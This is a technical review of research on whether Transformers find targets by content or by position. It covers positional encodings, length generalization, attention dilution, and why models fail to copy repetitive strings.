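The way developers prepare training text can also discourage some position rules. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) packed several unrelated examples into one context and shifted them at random, following common practice for language models. The same example can then start at many indices, which makes a rule based on absolute index unreliable. Packing preserves the distances within an example and the order of its clauses, so a rule based on relative offset or group index can still work.

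### What the causal mask rules out

The architecture favours a pointer or an index for some questions. In "Tim loves tea", the causal mask stops "tea" from affecting the vector at "Tim", so a model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name whose vector contains information about tea. The reflexive mechanism that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found uses a pointer to the name instead. A group index would also work, since the model could find "tea" in, say, the fourth clause and then retrieve the name from that clause.

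A content-based solution is still possible with the mask. An earlier head could copy "Tim" forward to the vector at "tea". The model could then match the "tea" in the question to the earlier "tea" and read the name from there. The mask rules out one direct match, and training determines whether the model learns a pointer, an index or a forward copy.

The architecture also gives some input positions more influence than others, which *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* describes as a position-bias prior. Stronger influence from the start or end of the input could help a model learn a rule for reading from there. But this influence is not itself a rule for finding a target, and the prior does not show that training will produce one.

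### Whether a solution exists and whether training finds it

A proof that a Transformer could find the target by content does not show that training will produce a model that does. This matters for theories of length generalization, which are meant to predict when a model trained on short inputs will also work on longer ones.

Zhou and colleagues base their prediction on RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a Transformer. They restricted it to operations that they expected Transformers to learn easily, and called the result RASP-L. Their conjecture is that a Transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

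- **Realizability:** one Transformer can perform the task at every length.
- **Simplicity:** a RASP-L program can express that solution.
- **Diversity:** no shorter RASP-L program fits the training data but fails elsewhere.

The first two conditions concern whether a suitable solution exists, and the diversity condition concerns which solution the model learns. It rules out training data on which a shorter position rule works just as well. In one task, models had to count from one number to another. Those trained on a range of lengths up to 60 were almost perfect at lengths up to 150, but those trained on a single length did not generalize to other lengths.

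The conjecture counts only some position rules as simple. A RASP-L program can compare two indices or move to the next or previous one, but it can't do arithmetic such as dividing an index by two. Kawata and colleagues' halfway rule needs that division to work at every length, while an induction head is part of RASP-L's standard library. The content rule therefore looks simpler by this measure, yet Kawata and colleagues prove that their model can learn the position rule.

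The two results are compatible because a model trained on only a few lengths can learn a separate link between two indices for each length, so it doesn't need to divide anything. Kawata and colleagues also study a model after two gradient updates, while the conjecture is about models trained until they are nearly perfect on the training data. Zhou and colleagues call their conjecture phenomenological, meaning that it predicts how trained models behave without claiming that the models' weights implement the RASP-L program.

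Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replacing ordinary training with an idealised procedure. For each context length $n$, the procedure takes the Transformers that give the right output on every input of length up to $n/2$ and selects one that comes close to minimising a penalty on features such as the number of layers, the size of the weights and the strength of positional attention across long distances.

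Huang and colleagues proved that if the only position information a task needs is repeating patterns of positions and relations between nearby tokens, the chosen Transformers eventually give the right output at every length up to $n$. They also ran experiments with ordinary training on 17 simple formal languages, training on lengths up to 50 and testing up to 150. The models generalised on the 13 languages for which the theory predicted success and failed on the other four.

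The theorem avoids the problem of choosing between content and position in two ways. First, its procedure uses every short input, including those in which the target has moved, so it rules out any shortcut that fails on one of them. Real training uses only a sample, which may contain no such input. Second, the procedure is defined to select the solution with the smallest penalty, whereas SGD may never reach that solution. Huang and colleagues leave both the sampling of training data and the behaviour of SGD to future work.

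Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, note that a solution can exist without training selecting it. They trained a single head to copy the token a fixed number of places before the query, so the test compared relative position with absolute position. With RoPE, the head learned the relative offset. With a learned absolute encoding, it fitted the same short sequences but kept attending to an absolute index on longer ones. When they replaced softmax attention with a linear version, the model again solved the task at the training lengths, but the solution it learned did not extend to longer inputs.

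## What fails when inputs grow longer

When Singh and colleagues trained a head to copy the token at a fixed offset, the version with a learned absolute encoding attended to the wrong index on longer inputs. A head can also fail on a long input while attending to the right token, if softmax spreads attention across so many tokens that the target gets too little weight. Or the head may not distinguish the target's position from another, giving both almost the same logit.

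Accuracy falls in all three cases, but the same repair won't work for each. Scaling up the logits would help a head that gives the target too little weight, but if a head gives the most weight to the wrong token, scaling would only increase that weight.

### Pinned to an old index

Singh and colleagues used strings of random tokens from a vocabulary of 20, and the query was always the last token. They trained the one-layer model on lengths from 8 to 16 and tested it on lengths up to 48. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.05.

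With an offset of 1, both encodings reached 1.00 at the training lengths. At unseen lengths, the learned absolute encoding dropped to about 0.07, while RoPE declined gradually to 0.83 at length 48.

The drop follows from how training updates the position vectors. Training inputs of at most 16 tokens use only the vectors for indices 0 to 15. The vectors for later indices don't affect the loss, so their gradients are exactly zero. They keep their random starting values unless training includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks them towards zero. In either case, they contain no information about the task.

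Suppose the offset is 3, so the target is three places before the last token. In a 16-token input, the last token is at index 15 and the target is at index 12. In a 48-token input, they are at indices 47 and 44, which have no trained position vectors. A head that always attends to index 12 then copies a token 32 places before the target, and that token matches the target by chance one time in 20.

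The proof shows that such a head can't follow the target to an untrained index, but not which index it will attend to most instead. In practice, that depended on the training. Singh and colleagues located the peak of the average attention in models trained with an offset of 2, where the target in the longest training inputs is at index 13. Without weight decay, the peak was at index 7.3 on average and varied between runs. With the strongest weight decay, it was at 12.7. Accuracy stayed between 0.08 and 0.10 either way.

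They also tried three repairs that need no further training, and all of them left accuracy at 0.05 or 0.06:

- **Interpolating the table:** stretch the 16 trained vectors to cover the longer input.
- **Rescaling the indices:** shrink the new indices to fit the trained range.
- **Clamping:** give every token after index 15 the vector for index 15.

Stretching and shrinking fail because they change the distances the head learned. If 48 tokens are spread evenly over positions 0 to 15, neighboring tokens are only about a third of a trained step apart. With the query at position 15, the target three tokens back is at 14.04. A head that learned to attend three trained steps back attends to position 12 instead, about nine tokens before the query.

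Clamping gives the query the position vector for index 15, so the head attends to the token actually at index 12. The target at index 44 has the same position vector as every other token from index 15 onwards, so the head can't distinguish it by position. Training on randomly chosen indices avoids the problem, as Singh and colleagues note, because it also trains the later vectors.

Staying at one index works if the target is always there. In *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, Han, Chai and Wang (2026) trained small models on inputs of 10 to 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 12. When the target was always at index 2 or always at index 5, single-head models with a learned absolute encoding scored 1.00 at length 80. RoPE models scored about 0.15 and had not learned the task even at the training lengths. When the target was the previous token,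 RoPE scored 0.87 at length 60, while the learned encoding scored 0.08, which is chance.

### Why a RoPE head can keep its offset

A RoPE logit depends on position only through the relative offset, so lengthening the input leaves the existing logits unchanged and adds new ones for tokens further away. The head therefore still attends most to the same offset as long as no new logit is higher than the target's. In Singh and colleagues' tests, the average attention peaked at the correct offset in every run and at every length.

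They explain this with what they call a carrier, a direction that all the keys share whatever their tokens are. The queries share it too, but turned back by the target offset $K$, so that RoPE's rotations line up the query with the key exactly $K$ tokens away. Averaged over tokens, the logit at distance $r$ is proportional to

$$g(r) = \sum_i p_i \cos\big((r-K)\,\theta_i\big)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle by which coordinate pair $i$ turns per token, and $p_i$ is the share of the carrier's squared length in that pair. At $r = K$ every cosine equals 1. At any other distance, at least one is lower, unless every pair in use has made a whole number of turns.

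This construction extends the one Barbero and colleagues gave for a previous-token head to other offsets and several frequencies. The trained heads came close to it. With an offset of 3, the shared direction accounted for 80% of the keys' squared length and 86% of the queries', compared with 1.6% if there were no shared direction. The cosine similarity between the average query and the average key was −0.40, and it rose to 0.87 when the key was rotated back by three tokens.

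The account doesn't fit an offset of 1, where the carrier's logit peaked at the query's own token and the head relied on a separate content term to avoid attending to itself. The carrier is one good solution but not the only possible one, because a head can give the target the highest logit with imperfect alignment, as Singh and colleagues' head did. They describe the carrier as forced because only perfect alignment brings every cosine to its maximum at the target, but that is a stricter condition than giving the target the highest logit.

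Other relative encodings also transfer their offsets, but they can't all represent the same offsets. ALiBi's penalty always favours the nearest tokens. Singh and colleagues' ALiBi head scored about 0.97 with an offset of 1 but only 0.11 to 0.13 with an offset of 2, because it still attended to the previous token. Han and colleagues prove that ALiBi's position term alone can't select the previous token, since the query's own token has no penalty. Their single-head ALiBi model scored 0.18 on that task. The two results differ for offset 1, perhaps because Singh and colleagues' models learned a content term that lowers the logit of the query's own token.

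### RoPE without softmax

A rule that depends only on relative offset can still fail at new lengths. Singh and colleagues showed this by replacing the softmax weights in the RoPE head with the raw logits divided by the input length. The table gives the accuracy for an offset of 2 at three head sizes.

| Attention | Entries per key | Length 16 | Length 32 | Length 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 16 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
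| Softmax | 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Softmax | 128 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear | 16 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Linear | 64 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Linear | 128 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The two larger linear heads solved the task at the training length without forming an aligned carrier. Training inputs contain only 16 offsets, from 0 to 15. A head with 64 entries per key has 32 coordinate pairs, each with its own strength and starting angle, so it can fit those 16 offsets in many ways. Most of these fits give arbitrary scores at offset 30.

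Singh and colleagues conclude that softmax removes this freedom. Yet the softmax heads were also trained on only 16 offsets, and the loss didn't directly constrain their logits at offset 30. They did well because they had learned a carrier, whose logit stays below its peak at distant offsets too. Why gradient descent finds the carrier remains open in their paper. Singh and colleagues also cite a proof by Sabbaghi and colleagues that a linear Transformer with a different relative encoding generalises to longer inputs, so linear attention doesn't always fail.

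The results held in a larger model with two layers, four heads per layer, an MLP and normalisation. This model had to copy the token three places back at every position, not only at the end. After training on lengths up to 16, the RoPE version scored 1.00 at length 48.

| Test length | Accuracy with learned absolute encoding | Share of positions within the trained range |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
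| 32 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 48 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

With the learned encoding, the model still copied correctly at positions that had trained vectors, but its accuracy fell to chance at the others. Its overall accuracy therefore closely followed the share of positions with trained vectors.

### The target's shrinking share of attention

Keeping the right offset doesn't keep the weight on it. Suppose the target's logit is $a$ and every other logit is at least $m$ lower, where $m$ is the margin. In an input of $L$ tokens, the other $L-1$ tokens contribute at most $(L-1)e^{a-m}$ to the softmax denominator. The target's weight is therefore

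$$w = \frac{e^{a}}{e^{a} + \sum_{\text{others}} e^{a_j}} \;\ge\; \frac{e^{a}}{e^{a} + (L-1)e^{a-m}} = \frac{1}{1+(L-1)e^{-m}}$$

The table gives this lower bound for a margin of 5, and the margin that would guarantee a weight of 0.9.

| Length | Lowest possible weight with a margin of 5 | Margin that guarantees a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.91 | 4.9 |
| 48 | 0.76 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 6.8 |
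| 1,000 | 0.13 | 9.1 |

The margin a head needs to keep its attention focused grows with the logarithm of the input length. *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model for tabular data, calls the loss of focus "attention fading" and cites a theoretical result that logits must scale with the logarithm of the length to keep attention sharp. If a head learned a margin of 5 on short inputs, nothing in that training would make the margin larger on long ones.

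The bound is the minimum weight on the target, and a head reaches it only if every other token's logit is exactly $m$ below the target's. In Singh and colleagues' model with an offset of 2, the margin was 2.30 because the tokens next to the target had logits not far below its own. This margin gives a bound of 0.18 at length 48, but the measured weight was 0.69 because most tokens had much lower logits. At length 16, the measured weight was 0.83.

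For an offset of 3, the target's weight roughly followed $1/(1.00 + 0.0096(L-1))$ at the tested lengths. If the same curve held at $L = 1{,}000$ tokens, the weight would be about 0.09.

A model can still answer correctly when its attention weight on the target is small. At a length of 1,000 and a margin of 5, the target could have a weight of 0.13 and every other token about 0.0009. If the other tokens are all different words, the target still contributes far more to the head's output than any of them. But if they are all the same filler word, that word gets a combined weight of 0.87. Singh and colleagues' model with an offset of 2 still had an accuracy of 1.00 at length 48, where its weight on the target had fallen to 0.69.

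How quickly the weight falls depends on how sharply the logit peaks at the target. When Singh and colleagues divided the same model width among four heads, each head had fewer frequencies to form a peak, and the average peak weight at length 48 fell from 0.69 to 0.30. T5's bias gives all distant tokens the same value, so each additional one takes the same share of attention. The accuracy of Singh and colleagues' T5-style head fell from 1.00 to 0.44, while RoPE's stayed at 1.00.

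*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) tested whether dilution causes errors by replacing softmax with ASEntmax, which can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. On a retrieval task at 256 times the training length, accuracy was 96.4% with ASEntmax and 80.2% with softmax. On reversing a sequence at four times the training length, it was 96.4% with ASEntmax and 0% with softmax. Dilution therefore seems to matter a great deal in some tasks, but it can't be the only problem, because every method failed on a sorting task beyond four times the training length.

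### When two positions look alike

A head can also fail to single out its target because another position gets nearly the same logit. Urrutia and colleagues (2026) measure this with what they call discrepancy, the largest gap between a head's highest and second-highest logits on inputs of a given length. If the discrepancy is zero, the head can't single out the target, however softmax transforms the logits.

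They calculated upper bounds for two heads built by hand, each with a single RoPE angle $\theta$ and queries and keys of length 1. One copies the token a given number of places back, and the other finds a token by its letter. For an input of $n$ tokens,

$$\Delta_{\text{index}}(n) \le \min\left\{1-\cos\theta,\; \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\right\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{letter}}(n) \le 1-\cos(\omega - n\theta)$$

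where $\omega$ is a full circle divided by the number of letters.

The index head gives a token $s$ places from the target a logit of $\cos(s\theta)$. The target's own logit is 1, so its margin over the other tokens is at most $1-\cos\theta$, the gap to its neighbours. A larger $\theta$ widens that gap but can bring the logits of distant tokens back close to 1. With $\theta = 0.8$, the angle $s\theta$ for a token 8 places away is about one full circle, and the logit is 0.993. For a token 55 places away, the angle is almost exactly seven full circles, and the logit is 0.9998. An input of 17 tokens is too short to contain a token 55 places from the target, but a longer input may contain one.

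The general proof divides the circle into $n$ equal arcs. At least two of the $n+1$ multiples of $\theta$ from 0 to $n\theta$ must fall in the same arc, so they are within $2\pi/n$ of each other, and the difference between their multipliers is a distance at which the head almost repeats itself. Since $1-\cos x$ is at most $x^2/2$, the gap is at most $2\pi^2/n^2$. This distance can be as large as $n$, but a target in the middle of the input has no competing positions more than about $n/2$ places away. For such a target, the constant can be up to four times larger, although the gap still shrinks with the square of the length.

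In the letter head, each letter has its own direction, and the directions of neighbouring letters are an angle $\omega$ apart. RoPE rotates keys further the farther they are from the query. The worst case is a token at the far end of the input that holds a neighbouring letter, because the rotation can make it look like a match. The table compares the bounds using the angles that Urrutia and colleagues took from their trained models, 0.8 for the number task and 0.0027 for the letter task, which used eight letters.

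| Length | Upper bound for the index head | Upper bound for the letter head |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.068 | 0.261 |
| 50 | 0.0079 | 0.204 |
| 100 | 0.0020 | 0.130 |
| 291 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 |

Queries and keys with larger norms would widen these gaps. To give the target ten times the weight of the next-highest position, the index head would have to multiply its logits by at least 34 for inputs of length 17, and by about 1,170 for inputs of length 100.

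Urrutia and colleagues then tested their trained 12-layer models on longer inputs by adding tokens before the section that contained the answer. These extra tokens were not needed to find the answer. The model trained on letter chains stayed above 90% accuracy up to a length of 850, about 50 times its training length, but the model trained on number chains barely generalised.

The theory predicts the direction of the results but doesn't fully explain them. An upper bound only limits how large a head's gap can be, so the higher bound for letters doesn't guarantee a large gap or success. The calculation also predicts that a letter head with one angle of 0.0027 could confuse two letters at a distance of about 291 tokens, yet the trained letter model worked at 850. That model had 64 frequencies per head and 12 layers, and 0.0027 was only a weighted average for one layer.

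Several frequencies also help an index head, because a token that lines up with the target in one pair is usually out of line in others. Singh and colleagues calculated $g$ for their 32 pairs with equal shares in each. The token next to the target reached 0.97 of the peak, but no token four or more places away exceeded 0.75. In such a head, the tokens that score closest to the target are mainly its neighbours, which are already present in short inputs.

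### Neighbouring positions in language models

RoPE needs fast frequencies to tell neighbouring tokens apart. Han and colleagues slowed all of RoPE's frequencies in a single-head model that had to copy the token three places back. At a tenth of the normal speed, the model scored 0.93 at length 60. At a hundredth, it scored 0.23 even at the training lengths. At that speed, the fastest pair of dimensions turned by 0.01 radians per token, so in every pair, a perfectly aligned neighbour had a logit within 0.005% of the target's.

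But fast frequencies can interfere with content matching. Suppose a matching token at distance $r$ has a logit of $1 + 0.5\cos r$, and a distractor always has a logit of 0.8. At distance 0, the match leads by 0.7. At distance 3, its logit is only 0.51, so the head attends more to the distractor. Without the fast term, the match would always lead by 0.2, but two neighbouring copies of it would have the same logit, so the head could not distinguish them.

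Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope*, call these two failures semantic reversal and positional insensitivity. Reversal means that a change of position alone makes a query prefer a different key. To measure sensitivity to position, they take the change in a logit $S$ when the key moves by one token and divide it by the overall size of the logit's components:

$$\frac{|S(r+1)-S(r)|}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

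The vector $z$ contains the strength of the query–key match in each coordinate pair before rotation. A head is insensitive at distance $r$ if this ratio is below a chosen threshold.

As inputs grow longer, more frequencies complete many turns and add fluctuations to the logits. In a typical setting for Llama 3 with 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair of dimensions completes more than 5,215 turns and the slowest about a hundredth of one. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a comparison between two keys has a maximum input length. Beyond it, either the preference between the keys reverses too often or no one-token shift changes the comparison enough to reach the threshold. This limit applies to one comparison in one head, so a model can avoid part of the problem by using some heads for content and others for position.

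They then estimated both weaknesses in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from queries and keys recorded on 49 long-context task settings. Reasoning tasks tended to rank as more vulnerable to reversal, and retrieval tasks with several keys as more vulnerable to insensitivity. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.658. Three tasks that required finding the item next to a target were the most vulnerable to reversal in Qwen but ranked between 34th and 38th in Llama.

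The rankings compare tasks, so they don't show that insensitivity caused a model's errors on a retrieval task. A more direct test is to change the strength of the fast frequencies or freeze their rotations. When Wu and colleagues made the changes that their rankings recommended, accuracy rose in 63.3% of the settings for Qwen, by up to 20 percentage points, and in 65.3% for Llama, by up to 25. But for each setting they chose the best of several adjustments and reported its accuracy on the same examples they used to choose it, so some gains would appear by chance.

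Rounding can make neighbouring positions identical even when the exact angles differ. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (Liu, 2026) derives a maximum for RoPE's base, the setting that determines how slowly the slowest pairs turn. Above that limit, one more token changes the angle by less than the number format can represent. For example, bf16 numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart. If software stored an angle of about 1.5 radians in bf16, a pair turning by 0.001 radians per token would turn for several tokens before the stored angle changed.

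### Do relative offsets transfer or not?

Singh and colleagues found that a RoPE head keeps its offset on longer inputs, whereas Urrutia and colleagues found that a RoPE model that counts back through its input does not generalise to them. The experiments differ in other respects, but both lengthened the input in essentially the same way, by putting more tokens before the target. This left the distances from the query to the target, and between the steps of a number chain, unchanged.

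| | Singh and colleagues' fixed-offset task | Urrutia and colleagues' number task |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to count back | The same in every input | 1 to 16 tokens, depending on the number |
| Steps in a row | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Training length | 8 to 16 tokens | Always 17 tokens |
| Layers | 1 or 2 | 12 |

The number of steps could magnify a weakness in counting, because errors accumulate. If each step works 80% of the time, a four-step chain succeeds only 41% of the time. But the number of steps can't explain the whole difference, because the model with letter chains stayed above 90% on the same numbers of steps.

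Having to handle many offsets may matter more. A head that always looks three places back needs only one alignment between queries and keys. The number model needs a different query direction for each number, and each direction must give the target position a higher logit than every other position. The model must also copy the token it finds only if that token is a letter. An occasional large logit at a new distance could therefore make the model fail on some numbers while it still works on others.

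The fixed training length is another possible cause. When every input has 17 tokens, the token three places before the end is always at the same absolute index. A 12-layer model can get absolute position from the causal mask, so it may have learned to use both the offset and the index. Adding tokens at the front would then change the index but not the offset. Singh and colleagues' one-layer head could not easily have learned to use the index, because its training lengths varied and its keys came directly from the token embeddings.

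Han and colleagues consider a single head that selects only by relative position and whose logit has one highest peak. They prove that such a head can keep finding its targets on ever longer inputs only if almost all the new queries require the same offset and the encoding can put the peak at that offset. Their trained single-head models with RoPE scored 1.00 at length 60 when the target was always five places back, but 0.10 when it was half the input's length back, because that distance grows with the input.

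This supports Singh and colleagues' result for a fixed offset. It doesn't predict the failure on number chains, where the offset depends on the content of the query but adding tokens at the front doesn't increase it. For any one number the offset is constant, so the theorem would allow it to transfer. The theorem also counts a target as found whenever it has the highest logit, however small the margin, so a head can meet that criterion and still lose accuracy to dilution.

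Han and colleagues' theory also excludes content and additional layers, which can change the outcome. Their ALiBi model scored 0.18 on copying the previous token with one layer and one head, but 1.00 with two layers of four heads. Success or failure in the single-head theory therefore doesn't predict how a full language model will perform. Larger models may also struggle to count back exactly. The commercial models' scores on one-step counting fell as the lists grew, although the distances grew too.

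Singh and colleagues trained one head on two offsets, with the last token indicating whether to look one or three places back. The head scored 1.00 at the training lengths, but they didn't test it on longer inputs. Running that test, then adding more offsets and holding the training length fixed, one change at a time, would show which difference makes the number model fail.

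## Copying repeated text, where content does not identify the source

The model trained on letter chains kept working on inputs too long for the model trained on number chains. Such results favour reading by content, but reading by position has the advantage when the task is to copy a repetitive string. In a copying task, the model receives a string and a marker, and must output the same string and then stop. If the string repeats itself, several source tokens can have the same neighbours, and only position distinguishes them.

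A fixed relative offset doesn't work either, because the distance back to the next token to copy depends on the string's length. If three marker tokens separate the string from its copy, that distance is 7 places for a five-token string and 102 for a hundred-token string. A position rule therefore has to count from a marker. For example, after outputting four tokens, the model must copy the fifth token of the source.

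### Matching the last few tokens

A model can avoid counting by matching n-grams, which are sequences of *n* tokens. It takes the last *n* tokens of its output, finds the same sequence in the source and copies the token that follows it. An induction head works the same way but matches a shorter sequence.

*Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen, 2024) gives an example where matching two tokens fails. The string to copy is "c d e c d f". If a pair occurs twice, the model uses the earlier occurrence. The table starts from the third token.

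| Last two tokens of the output | Where they occur in the source | Next output | Correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| c d | Slots 1–2 and 4–5 | e | e |
| d e | Slots 2–3 | c | c |
| e c | Slots 3–4 | d | d |
| c d | Slots 1–2 and 4–5 | e | f |

After this mistake, the model's last two tokens are again "d e", so it keeps repeating "c d e" and never reaches "f". If it used the later occurrence instead, it would output "f" after the first "c d" and finish with "c d f". The same ambiguity can therefore make a copy too long or too short. Matching three tokens would solve this example, because "e c d" occurs only once, but a longer repeated sequence would cause the same problem.

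*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this method, showed how a two-layer Transformer could carry it out. Some first-layer heads can attend only to the last few tokens, each with a window of a different width. Combining their averages recovers the individual tokens. For example, three times the average of the last three tokens, minus twice the average of the last two, leaves the token two places back. The second layer then compares the latest n-gram with the one before each source token, without using position.

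Jelassi and colleagues proved that this model's error rate is lower than the chance that the string contains the same n-gram twice. For a random string of $L$ tokens from an alphabet of $D$ letters, that chance is below $L^2/D^n$. With 100 tokens, 26 letters and $n$ = 5, it is less than 0.0009. The guarantee is useless for long strings of zeros and ones, because only 32 different five-digit binary sequences exist and any string of more than 36 digits must repeat one.

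They also trained a model of about 160 million parameters with the same kind of windowed heads. After training on random strings of up to 50 letters, it copied strings of up to 1,000 letters almost perfectly. When they planted duplicate sequences in the test strings, duplicates of up to four tokens made little difference, but accuracy began to fall at five. On ordinary random strings, the model's accuracy closely matched that of a perfect five-token matcher. Duplicates wouldn't affect a model that tracked its position by counting, so these results are good evidence that the model copied by content.

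### How repetition in training changes the rule

Random strings rarely repeat five letters, so training rarely required that model to learn another rule. Friedman and colleagues varied the amount of repetition in training. Their task imitated ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that fits parts of the user's sentence into stock phrases. It turns "It seems like you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?", which requires copying "hate" from the right part of the sentence. The training data used random letters instead of words, and the models had eight layers and no position encoding.

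To compare content with position, Friedman and colleagues scored the final layer's queries at each copying step against two sets of keys from other inputs. One set had the right preceding tokens but the wrong position, and the other had the right position but the wrong preceding tokens. Without position encoding, only position tags in the keys could identify the right position.

In models trained with little repetition, keys with the right preceding tokens got a higher average logit than keys in the right place once at least three tokens matched. Only the model trained with moderate repetition still gave the higher logit to keys in the right place at the longest match tested. At that length, the model trained on the most repetitive text gave the higher logit to keys with the right preceding tokens, so reliance on position did not simply increase with repetition. A longer match raised the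 logit in every model, so all of them used content.

The models' accuracy on new data broadly fits these measurements:

- **More repetition than in training:** the model trained on the least repetitive text did well on similar text but much worse on repetitive text.
- **Less repetition than in training:** the model trained on the most repetitive text did poorly.
- **Different amounts of repetition overall:** the model trained with moderate repetition did best.
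- **Longer passages to copy:** after training on passages of up to 20 tokens, models trained with less repetition did better on passages of up to 50.

Content matching therefore seems to work better on longer inputs, while matching by position seems to work better on repeated text. But no head followed just one rule. Within a model, most final-layer heads gave similar results, and both content and position affected their logits. Friedman and colleagues did not ablate or patch the heads, so the logits don't show how much each rule contributed to the model's answers.

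### Large models on repetitive strings

Large commercial models also have trouble copying repetitive text. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in June 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had to copy repetitive strings of two symbols, or turn lists of simulated measurements into Python lists. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer, often to well below 50%.

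In their clearest test of repetition, Wen and colleagues used strings with a fixed length of 1,000 letters. They repeated a short block of a's and b's, then changed each letter with a fixed probability. With four-letter blocks, a 2% chance of changing each letter leaves about 92% of the blocks intact, and a 25% chance leaves about 32%. All three models in this test were less accurate when more blocks were intact. A model that copied by counting its position would copy all these strings equally well.

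Wen and colleagues suspect that the models mix content matching with counting, which would explain why both repetition and length cause errors. They looked for both in the attention maps of a two-layer RoPE model trained to copy strings of zeros and ones. Some first-layer attention went to the markers around the source, which could help the model measure its position. Some went to tokens a fixed distance back, as in the first step of an induction circuit. Second-layer attention went to the correct tokens and also to wrong ones nearby. The maps fit the explanation, but without swaps or ablations they can't show what each head contributes.

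Runs of a single letter are an extreme case of repeated text. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that large models copied random text almost perfectly but often failed on long runs. Asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 returned 79,984 characters. On other runs of 300, it stopped early or returned nothing.

A run of 300 b's may be only 75 tokens, because some tokenizers, such as OpenAI's, group four b's into one token. If Qwen's output also used four-letter tokens, its answer was 19,996 tokens long, just under the test's limit of 20,000, so the limit was probably the only thing that ended it.

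N-gram matching could explain both the long and the short copies. Inside a run, the last few b's match at almost every position, and nearly every match is followed by another b. Only the match at the end of the run is followed by the end marker. A model that spreads its attention over all the matches keeps writing b's, and one that attends to the last match stops too soon. N-gram matching doesn't explain Qwen's 112 empty answers, all on repetitive strings.

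### Why one more letter may change nothing

In a run of one letter, choosing the next letter is easy, but stopping at the right point is hard. In the first layer of most Transformers, identical letters have identical value vectors, so moving attention from one to another doesn't change the head's output. The length of the run can affect that output only by changing the attention weight on something else, such as the start marker.

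That effect shrinks quickly as the number of letters grows. If a head attends equally to the marker and to every letter, the marker's weight is 1/301 for 300 letters and 1/302 for 301. The difference is about 0.000011, but neighbouring bf16 numbers near 1/301 are 0.000015 apart, so rounding can make the two lengths indistinguishable.

Guo and colleagues proved that some Transformers cannot keep count at all once repeated text is long enough. Their theorem covers models whose only explicit position information is a number added to each attention logit, where that number stops changing beyond some distance. These include NoPE models and a version of ALiBi that calculates each penalty by adding to the previous one and rounding. The proof also assumes that every number has $p$ bits and that softmax adds its terms from left to right, rounding after each addition.

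Under these assumptions, adding the same number repeatedly eventually stops changing the total. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 1 rounds back to 1,000. A $p$-bit format has at most $2^p$ different numbers, so the total must stop changing within $2^p$ additions.

Once the run is long enough, another copy of the letter no longer changes the first layer's output at the last token. The second layer then receives identical vectors, and its own sums stop changing in the same way. In a NoPE model with $D$ layers, the next-token logits are constant after at most

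$$D \times 2^p$$

copies of the letter. Now suppose the model has to copy a run longer than this. Just before the last letter it must output another letter, and just after it must output the end marker. Its logits are the same in both cases. If it copies the whole run correctly, it therefore keeps repeating the letter until the context is full. Making the model wider doesn't help.

The threshold depends heavily on numerical precision. For a six-layer NoPE model, it is 1,536 copies with 8-bit numbers but 393,216 with 16-bit. Counting may fail well below the threshold, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. The proof also excludes RoPE, and Guo and colleagues note that exact sums could still carry information about length. Commercial models' endless copying resembles the loop in the proof, but the resemblance doesn't show that the same rounding caused it.

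### Distance from a marker as a key

A model can keep its place in a run by using each token's distance from a marker as the key for finding that token. Guo and colleagues make this possible by rotating the values, whereas RoPE rotates the queries and keys. In their method, a head rotates the value at index $j$ back by $j$ steps and its output at index $t$ forward by $t$ steps. If the head attends only to a marker at index $j$, its output is the marker's value rotated by $t - j$ steps, so the output's direction gives the distance from the marker.

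Each first-layer head completes a circle after a small prime number of steps, called its period. It therefore records only the remainder when a token's distance from the start marker is divided by its period. Suppose three heads have periods of 2, 3 and 5, and a source token is 17 places after the start marker. The remainders are 1, 2 and 2. By the Chinese remainder theorem, no other distance from 0 to 29 gives the same three remainders, because 2 × 3 × 5 = 30.

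When the model has copied 16 tokens, its latest token is 16 places after the marker that starts the copy, with remainders 0, 1 and 1. The second layer turns each of these forward by one step, giving 1, 2 and 2, and looks for the source token with matching remainders. Before scaling, the logit for a source token at distance $d$ is

$$\sum_{q \in \{2,3,5\}} \left[\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(d-17)}{q}\right) - 1\right]$$

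This is 0 when all the remainders match and negative otherwise:

| Distance from the start marker | Remainders for 2, 3 and 5 | Logit before scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1, 2, 2 | 0 |
| 18 | 0, 0, 3 | −4.19 |
| 23 | 1, 2, 3 | −0.69 |
| 47 | 1, 2, 2 | 0 |

Scaling up the logits puts almost all the attention on distance 17, as long as the source is too short to contain distance 47. The model then copies the token at distance 17 if it is a letter, regardless of which letter, and stops if it is the marker that ends the source.

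This is another case of position stored as content: the second-layer head is formally symbolic, but the model as a whole copies by position.

Guo and colleagues proved that, for any sufficiently large length, two such layers can copy every string up to that length if each position has an exact counter for every period. The number of heads grows slowly with the length. For example, periods of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 together distinguish 30,030 distances.

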